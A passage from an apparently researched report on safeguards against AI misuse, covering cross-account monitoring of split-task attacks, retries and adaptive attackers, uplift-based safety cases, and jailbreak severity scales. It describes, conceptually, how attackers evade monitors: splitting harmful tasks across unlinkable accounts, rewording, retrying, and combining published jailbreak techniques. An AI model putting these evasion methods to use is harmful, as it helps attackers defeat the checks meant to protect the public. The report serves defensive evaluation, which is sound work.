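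A commercial service probably has far more harmless traffic per attack than this, and the method's advantage shrinks as that traffic grows. Refusing a request in one of every 70 harmless conversations would also annoy many customers. The method may be more practical for selecting accounts for review than for refusing requests automatically.

Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter a split task across several clusters and delay its detection, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster too long and cause false positives. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to address both problems. They also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor became more likely to flag people who kept trying to find a jailbreak, because these people reused variants of the same attack under new accounts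 and the variants accumulated. A system built to catch split tasks can therefore restore some of the protection lost when a banned user returns.

A monitor must also flag misuse at the right time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, some containing split tasks and others containing prompt injections. For each harmful transcript, they marked a window from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. A flag after the window comes too late to prevent the harm, while a flag before it stops the agent when it is still doing something harmless.

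With false positives limited to 10 per cent, most set-ups flagged between 78 and 96 per cent of the split tasks at some point. The set-ups that judged the agent's actions did best on timing, but their first flag fell inside the window in only 33 to 50 per cent of cases. Almost all their other flags came early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

Preparatory steps are often dual-use, so a monitor that flags them early enough to stop an attack will tend to stop honest users at the same point. Pramod and colleagues found a related weakness when they replaced the agent's first harmful act with a refusal. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these conversations, although the agent had done nothing wrong. The language models behind the monitors were apparently reacting to the subject as well as to the agent's behaviour.

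A single language model wrote the agents' side of all the transcripts and simulated their tools, and the attackers did not adapt to the monitors. Pramod and colleagues accept that a good score is no evidence of robustness against someone trying to evade detection.

### Accounts that the service cannot link

Monitoring across accounts needs some sign that the accounts belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked what a service can achieve when an attacker leaves no such sign. Part of their answer is a mathematical proof that starts by comparing two worlds.

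Three accounts each request one part of a harmful program. A single attacker might own all three and combine the answers on his own computer, or three strangers might each need one part for ordinary work. If the requests, the accounts and the order of events are identical in both cases, any monitor will make the same decisions in both. A more intelligent monitor does not help, because the service has no way to observe who receives the answers, which is the fact needed to tell the cases apart.

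If nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from honest ones, the service can stop him only by refusing honest users as well. Suppose that a task has four parts and that ten honest users also request each part. To be certain of stopping the attack, the service has to refuse everyone who asks for one of the parts, which means 10 of the 40 honest users, or 25 per cent. If it may refuse only 1 per cent of them on average, it can afford to do this for one attack in 25, and the attacker's chance of success is

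1 − 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.96.

Even a monitor that recognises every part perfectly cannot do better under these conditions. If everyone may try each request up to ten times, the attacker's chance of success rises to 0.996. To stop him, the service has to refuse him ten times in a row, but it then also refuses honest users ten times, which uses up its allowance. This effect depends on counting every refusal. Sun and colleagues show that if the service instead counts an honest user once, and only when all his tries fail, the trade-off no longer depends on the number of tries.

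The service does much better if it can recognise honest users. When the honest requests for a part come mostly from established accounts and the attacker's come from new ones, it can serve the established accounts and refuse newcomers. In simulated traffic where the attacker had one try, this stopped every attack and blocked about 0.80 per cent of the honest requests for the same parts. When honest users also arrived through new accounts, stopping every attack meant blocking 17.5 per cent of those requests. Retries helped the attacker even when honest requests came mostly from established accounts. With false blocks limited to 1 per cent, the attacker succeeded 37 per cent of the time with two tries and 92 per cent with 16.

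Sun and colleagues also tested practical defences. They assembled 91 cybersecurity programming tasks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. Commercial models refused each complete task, and the attacker's own model could not do it unaided. But the attacker's model could split the task into requests that a guarded service answered, then combine the answers into a working program. They matched these requests with 11,393 benign requests for the same functions.

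The comparison covered ten policies. One was no defence, eight were monitors that a service could build, and the tenth had privileged access to an exact record of which request supplies which part. Each policy could block at most 1 per cent of the matched benign requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic.

No policy within both limits reliably stopped the attacks. On the main test set, the best policy within the limits let 97.6 per cent of attacks succeed at the first try. The privileged policy could stop them all, but only by blocking 22 per cent of the matched benign requests. On kinds of task new to the defences, every policy within the limits let at least 99 per cent of attacks succeed at the first try and all of them by the second.

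The attacker also gains by learning. In separate simulations, he could vary how he presented his requests and used his accounts, and saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request. He chose by Thompson sampling, a method that increasingly favours what has worked but still tries alternatives. He succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for an attacker who kept to one profile and 99.8 per cent for one who knew the odds from the start. These figures come from 3,072 simulated settings, not a live service, but they suggest that assuming independent retries can badly underestimate an attacker's chance of success. They also conflict with the assumption in Ling and colleagues' security game that each failure makes the next try harder.

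One of the eight monitors, adapted from the clustering system in Brown and colleagues' 2026 study, blocked nothing within the limits. This does not contradict the original result. The harmless traffic in the original tests was mostly ordinary coding and web tasks, so parts of an attack could stand out, whereas here honest users made the same requests as every part of the attack. Monitoring across accounts can work for requests that few honest users make, but it fails when many honest users make the same requests as the attackers.

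Public records of AI use do not show who combines which answers, so it is unknown how often honest users need the same parts in practice. Sun and colleagues found that monitoring works better when fewer benign requests resemble the attacker's. With only one matched benign request for each of the attacker's requests, their best monitor within the limits held the attacker to 40 per cent on the first try, though this rose to 84 per cent by the fifth. This gives developers another reason to look for steps that few honest users need when choosing what to block.

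Sun and colleagues propose remedies that supply the missing information or restrict what an attacker can combine. Reliable identity checks would let the service link the attacker's accounts, as verified access does for some cybersecurity work. Payments and rate limits would make it harder to create new identities and retry. A developer can also control how people use the answers, for example by running an agent's work in the developer's own isolated environment and limiting which tools the agent can use. Each remedy makes the service less open or less private for honest users, and Sun and colleagues have not measured how well any of them works.

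### Attack-path analysis and red-team lists under adaptation

Both ways of choosing blocks can fail against these responses, for different reasons.

| Attacker's response | Where attack-path analysis fails | Where a static red-team list fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | The analyst enters the chance of success for one attempt | A low rate per attempt hides how many requests succeed eventually |
| Changes route | The map lacks the new route | The list has no routes, so nobody sees where a block will send the attacker |
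| Switches model | The map covers only one developer's system, or is out of date | The test covers only one developer's system |
| Splits the task | The map treats a step as a single request | The list contains whole harmful requests, and the grader passes each harmless part |

An analyst can correct most of the failures in the middle column by revising the map. She can replace the chance per attempt with the chance over a realistic number of tries, add other companies' models as alternatives, and divide a step into the parts an attacker might request separately. Each addition needs an estimate, and there may be little evidence to base it on. A tester can also run each request many times and add the parts of split tasks to the test. But a grader has no reason to mark a harmless answer to one part as a failure, and the score would not show which parts together complete a task.

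The six-step example from the discussion of budgets shows how retries affect each choice. As before, the attacker can switch routes after a failure, and each block cuts his chance of success per try to a tenth. He now gets either one try or ten independent tries at every step, whether or not it is blocked.

| Blocked steps | Attacker's chance, one try per step | Attacker's chance, ten tries per step |
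|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| b and d (from the list) | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| b, d and e | 0.047 | 0.71 |
| c and e (from the map) | 0.040 | 0.56 |

The list-led choice is almost worthless against an attacker who gets ten tries, because it leaves the route through e and f open and he will eventually get through. The path-led choice still stops nearly half of the attacks. Blocking c also holds up better than blocking b and d, because b and d are alternatives and the attacker gets ten tries at each. But blocking c still turns away more legitimate users.

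None of these sets is safe from an attacker who can split a blocked step. If the attacker divides c into parts that the safeguard accepts, the route through a, b and c is again worth 0.20 in a single try, as much as if the developer had blocked nothing. Blocking two steps on every route would protect against this but would cause more refusals. The example also assumes that the map is complete, and an unmapped route would weaken the path-led choice as it did before.

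None of the studies discussed here tests path-led and list-led choices of blocks against the same adaptive attacker. Shin and colleagues tested path-led blocks against a learning attacker but had no list-led blocks for comparison, while Sun and colleagues compared monitors without asking which steps a developer should protect. A fair test would allow both sets of blocks the same level of false positives and give the attacker the same number of tries, the same substitute models and the same freedom to split tasks against each set.

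## Estimating the remaining risk and responding after release

Once a developer has chosen its safeguards and tested them against adaptive attackers, it has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the system. The attackers' success rates in these tests are not enough to decide this, because they don't measure how many people would keep trying long enough to succeed, or how many would have succeeded without the system.

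The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for evaluating safeguards. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Retests matter because new jailbreaks can make a safeguard inadequate after release. The Institute also recommends that outside organisations either gather the evidence or check it.

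The last step is the hardest, because the developer has to know how strong a safeguard must be to keep the risk at a given level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In this one, a hypothetical developer has an assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and has to show that it adds less than a set amount of risk. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

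### From red-team hours to added risk

Threat-modelling experts first write a set of harmful requests representing what an attacker on the pathway would need to ask. A red team then tries to get answers from the safeguarded assistant. Its members may reword or split the requests, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer the assistant would give without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting past the safeguards.

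This method uses an analysis of the attack pathway to choose the requests on a red team's list. The red team's results then show how much the safeguards slow an attacker on that pathway. Only the requests are fixed, so the red team can adapt its attacks as a real attacker would.

Measuring in hours also accounts for retries, which a success rate per attempt leaves out. A safeguard that stops 90 per cent of independent attempts delays an attacker by only ten minutes on average if each attempt takes one minute. Measuring time can also show progress while every system can still be broken. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the AI Security Institute could still bypass every system it had tested, but its red-teamers needed longer to find a universal jailbreak, which had once taken them minutes.

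The developer tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team determines the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks for new accounts. Experts then adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

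The hypothetical developer updates its models against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. Experts judge that a real attacker could use only three answers a day, but a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list before the next update. So during the test, the developer also updates its models after every third fulfilled request.

The uplift model converts these hours into risk. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to work on it and how much damage a success would do. They also estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time, both without an assistant and with one that has no safeguards. Let Q be the number of useful requests an attacker makes per hour when nothing blocks him, and E(r) the time he needs to get past the safeguards for r requests. Then

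chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) hours = chance without safeguards after r/Q hours.

The attacker makes the same progress but takes longer, so some attackers give up before they finish. The developer averages the chance of success over the amounts of time different attackers are willing to spend, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage per success. The developer then subtracts the same estimate for a world without the assistant to get the risk that the assistant adds.

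### A worked case

In a simplified hypothetical case, everyone who completes the necessary work has a 2 per cent chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier has none. The work takes 300 hours without the assistant and 100 hours with it if it has no safeguards. The red team needs 45 hours to get past the safeguards and would have lost three accounts, each of which adds 5 hours. The safeguards therefore add 60 hours, bringing the total time with the assistant to 160 hours.

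| Situation | Hours required | People willing to spend them | Expected successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 2 | 0.04 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 160 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The safeguards reduce the added risk by five sixths, from 0.96 to 0.16 expected successes a year, because 40 of the 50 people would give up before completing 160 hours of work. Success would still be possible for anyone who kept going.

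If the developer's threshold is 0.10, it cannot release the system until it has added enough hours that only seven people would persist, since 7 × 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.10. If the chance of success were 4 per cent instead of 2, the added risk would be 0.32, but the safeguards would still remove five sixths of the risk the system would add without them. The proportional reduction is therefore more reliable than the absolute figure, although the decision to release depends on the absolute figure.

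The number of people willing to persist is probably the least certain input, because nobody can survey would-be attackers. If 20 people instead of 10 would spend 160 hours, the added risk would be 0.36, more than twice the original estimate, even with the same red-team results.

Developers can get better evidence of the difference between working with and without the assistant. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes human uplift trials, in which one group works with a model and a control group works without it. Such trials could help a developer estimate the 100 and 300 hours in the example. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that red-team reports rarely include a comparison with ordinary tools such as web search. Without that comparison, a developer can't separate the risk its assistant adds from the risk that already existed.

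### Testing the assumptions

The estimate depends on how well the requests represent what attackers would ask. If the experts include too many requests that the safeguards block easily, the measured evasion time will be too long. Red-teamers may also choose the order of their requests and start with the easiest. Clymer and colleagues consider this cautious, because a real attacker has to obtain what he needs at each stage. But a red-teamer who fulfils half of the requests may have covered half of every step, or all of some steps and none of the others, and the total doesn't distinguish these cases. Clymer and colleagues suggest a variation that solves this by grouping requests by category and scoring each red-teamer on the category with the fewest fulfilled requests. A developer could use the steps of the pathway as the categories.

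The red team must also be at least as able as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring skilled contractors who get bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, and adding participants from a public bounty programme. These people will usually be better than a novice at finding jailbreaks, but a novice can copy a jailbreak that somebody else has published, so the red team should be compared with the best technique a novice can obtain. If a published jailbreak reduced the evasion time in the example from 60 hours to 20, and 30 people were willing to spend the resulting 120 hours, the added risk would be 0.56 instead of 0.16.

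Short tests are especially likely to overestimate safeguards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that protections against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in tests by the security company Gray Swan. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release, with months to search for jailbreaks and access to any that appear online.

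A test's budget also limits what it can show. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI puts the cost for those models above $14,200. That is a strong result relative to the other two models, but $14,200 is less than half of the $30,000 limit in the safety case's definition of a novice, so the test does not show that a universal jailbreak is beyond a novice's budget.

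The safety case also assumes that only one pathway could push the added risk above the threshold. In the worked case, suppose that a second route takes 140 hours with the assistant, has the same 2 per cent chance of success and passes through no safeguards. Before the developer added safeguards, attackers had no reason to use it because the first route took only 100 hours. Now that the first takes 160, they will switch. If 20 people would spend 140 hours, the added risk is

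20 × 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.36.

The developer's evaluation would still give 0.16, because the red team tested only requests from the first route. The second route may have seemed unimportant during threat modelling because the first was easier.

Rerouting within the pathway breaks a related assumption, that attackers will make the same requests in the same order and only spend more time evading the safeguards. Suppose one step accounts for 50 of the 60 evasion hours. If another tool can do that step in 10 extra hours, the attacker needs only 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 hours, and the added risk is again 0.56. Continued red-teaming of the blocked requests may not reveal either change of route, because neither has to make those requests easier to jailbreak.

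Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a representative set of requests is hard to write because there are so many routes. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If attackers can't get the assistant to do these, they probably can't get it to do other tasks in the same category. This could help with several routes that pass through the same safeguards, but not with a route that avoids them or uses another company's model.

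The remaining assumption is that the developer can repair a failure within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that removed all protection. With their example inputs, the yearly rate of risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a repair within one month was fast enough. They emphasise that the one-month figure is arbitrary and would be too long for harm that an attacker could cause in a few days.

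In the worked case, an attacker working 40 hours a week would finish the necessary 100 hours in two and a half weeks, before the repair. If attempts are spread evenly over the year and the safeguards fail completely for one month, the added risk for the year is approximately

11/12 × 0.16 + 1/12 × 0.96 = 0.23.

This estimate may be too low, because people who had given up or never tried could make an attempt when they hear of the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues leave out this surge in their simulation by assuming that releasing the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts.

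The uplift model assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also considers "target uplift", meaning that AI lets attackers reach larger or better-defended victims. If target uplift increased the damage from each assisted success by half, the safeguarded assistant in the example would add the equivalent of 0.26 ordinary successes instead of 0.16. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with very uncertain inputs. They recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

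### Deciding which jailbreaks to repair first

A developer can fix a jailbreak within a month only if it learns about the jailbreak in time. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that developers need effective channels for outside researchers to report jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* says that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute support such reporting programmes, but warn that sorting and managing the submissions can take considerable work.

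Developers need some way to decide which reports are urgent. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale has four axes:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond his existing tools;
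- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The first two axes describe what the attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a practical problem. Capability gain depends on the quality of the answers. The score falls if only some are correct and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out. Breadth scores zero if the technique works on only one vulnerability. Discoverability is highest for a public technique and lowest for one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential.

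The scores add up to a provisional level. Anthropic can raise the level if it believes the scale underestimates the danger, but cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Under this rule, a jailbreak's rating depends on when it is rated. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw would have received a higher rating in December 2021, but would now be rated CJS-0. A developer should therefore reconsider its ratings as other tools improve. It should also test old jailbreaks on each new model, since one that extracted little of value from one model might extract much more from its successor.

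In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a similar framework for all developers. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that the framework closely resembles the draft from Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it.

| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
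| What the attacker gains | Capability gain and breadth | Capability gain and capability scope |
| How easily attackers can use it | Ease of weaponisation and discoverability | Ease of deployment and ease of discovery |
| Highest score for capability gain | 4, for expert-level output or major help to experts | 3, for ability similar to the model's without safeguards |
| Role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring; otherwise it is added to the other scores | Acts as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |
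| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4, which Anthropic may raise but not lower | Low to critical |

The methods differ mainly in how they treat capability gain. In a simple sum, a jailbreak that gives attackers little help can still score highly because it is broad, public and easy to use. Using capability gain as a ceiling on the score prevents minor jailbreaks from crowding out serious ones. But it may underrate a technique that gives a little help to a very large number of people, whose attempts could together do more harm than a few attacks by experts.

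The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Business Standard's *Explained* adds that the Forum planned to test the framework against different jailbreaks. A common scale could help developers and governments discuss how urgent a finding is. Assessors would still have to agree on what attackers could already do with other tools for their scores to be consistent.

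### Several jailbreaks together

Scoring jailbreaks one at a time can greatly underestimate their combined effect. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an attacker has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each step with the assistant's help and a 0.2 chance without it. One jailbreak unlocks help with the first two steps, and another unlocks help with the last two.

| Jailbreaks available | Chance of completing the attack |
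|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 |
| Either one | 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.026 |
| Both | 0.8⁴ = 0.41 |

Each jailbreak alone increases the chance by about 0.024, but together they increase it by 0.41, far more than the 0.048 obtained by adding their separate effects. If a developer left the first one open because it seemed minor, the second would be far more dangerous.

Attackers can also combine techniques within a single prompt. FAR.AI's searches drew on more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. Compared with random combinations, expert-guided ones produced far more universal jailbreaks and were far more likely to work in at least three areas of misuse. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, someone could find the components of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a web search. A developer therefore can't dismiss a technique just because it achieves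 little alone.

Anthropic's draft partly addresses this problem by allowing a higher level when a jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a materially greater risk, but an assessor has to notice the connection. The draft is also unclear about whether Anthropic could raise the rating of a jailbreak that has no capability gain of its own. Tom's Hardware and Business Standard describe the Forum's four scores as applying to individual jailbreaks.

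The developer can check this more systematically with a pathway map by marking every step that an open jailbreak unlocks, recalculating the attacker's best route, and first fixing the jailbreak whose removal most reduces the attacker's chance of success. In the four-step example, fixing either jailbreak would reduce that chance from 0.41 to 0.026, so the developer could start with whichever is quicker to fix. A technique that rewords requests may also strengthen another that works on the same step, so the red team should test the open jailbreaks together as well as add them to the map.

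### When to move the safeguards

Repairing a jailbreak restores protection at a step the developer already chose to block, while reallocation changes which steps the developer blocks or how strongly it blocks them. Reallocating takes time and may introduce new false positives, so a developer shouldn't do it after every report. It should reallocate when new information means a different set of blocks would leave less added risk for the same budget.

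The clearest reason to block another step after release is that attackers have found a new route. In the worked case, attackers who switch to the unprotected 140-hour route add a risk of 0.36. Adding another 50 hours to the blocked route would achieve nothing, since attackers have already left it. The developer should instead look for a step to block on the new route or, if possible, one that both routes share.

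The developer's own updates can create new routes to misuse. The AI Security Institute treats major changes to a released system as a reason for new tests, such as when the model gains web search, can handle longer inputs or can be trained further by customers. The Institute also watches for outside developments, such as new software for running agents. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* points out that a safety case may also need revision because a part of the pathway that doesn't involve AI has become easier.

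A developer may need either more or fewer blocks after a stronger model becomes freely available. Suppose such a model reduces the time needed without the developer's assistant from 300 hours to 150, and 15 people are willing to spend that long. The expected number of successes without the assistant rises to 0.30. An attacker would now choose the free model over the safeguarded assistant, which takes 160 hours, so the assistant adds no risk unless the two are more useful together. A developer that tracks only the risk its assistant adds would therefore see an improvement, even though the total risk has risen from 0.20 to 0.30.

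The developer could now remove up to 10 hours of evasion time without attracting attackers back to its assistant. Removing all the safeguards would be a mistake, because the assistant would then take 100 hours and add 0.70 expected successes. The developer should compare the free model with its own at each step. It can relax blocks where the free model is equally good and use the savings to strengthen blocks where its own model is still well ahead. If the free model makes a previously difficult step easy, the developer may also have to strengthen its blocks at the remaining difficult steps.

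The third reason is a change in how people misuse the system. OpenAI reports more attempts to use its models for harm as they become more capable, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. If the number of attempts doubles and nothing else changes, the expected harm doubles. This may justify a larger budget, but it does not by itself show that the developer is blocking the wrong steps. If attempts shift from one step to another, or from novices to experienced groups, that is stronger evidence that the developer needs to reallocate the budget.

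To detect such shifts, the developer has to record suspected misuse by step and estimate how much it is missing. If blocked requests fall at one step, attackers may have given up, moved to another route or learned to avoid detection. New red-team tests can help distinguish these cases. If the red team gets past the safeguard in fewer hours than before, the developer should repair it. If the time has not changed, the developer should look for attackers on other routes before concluding that they have given up.
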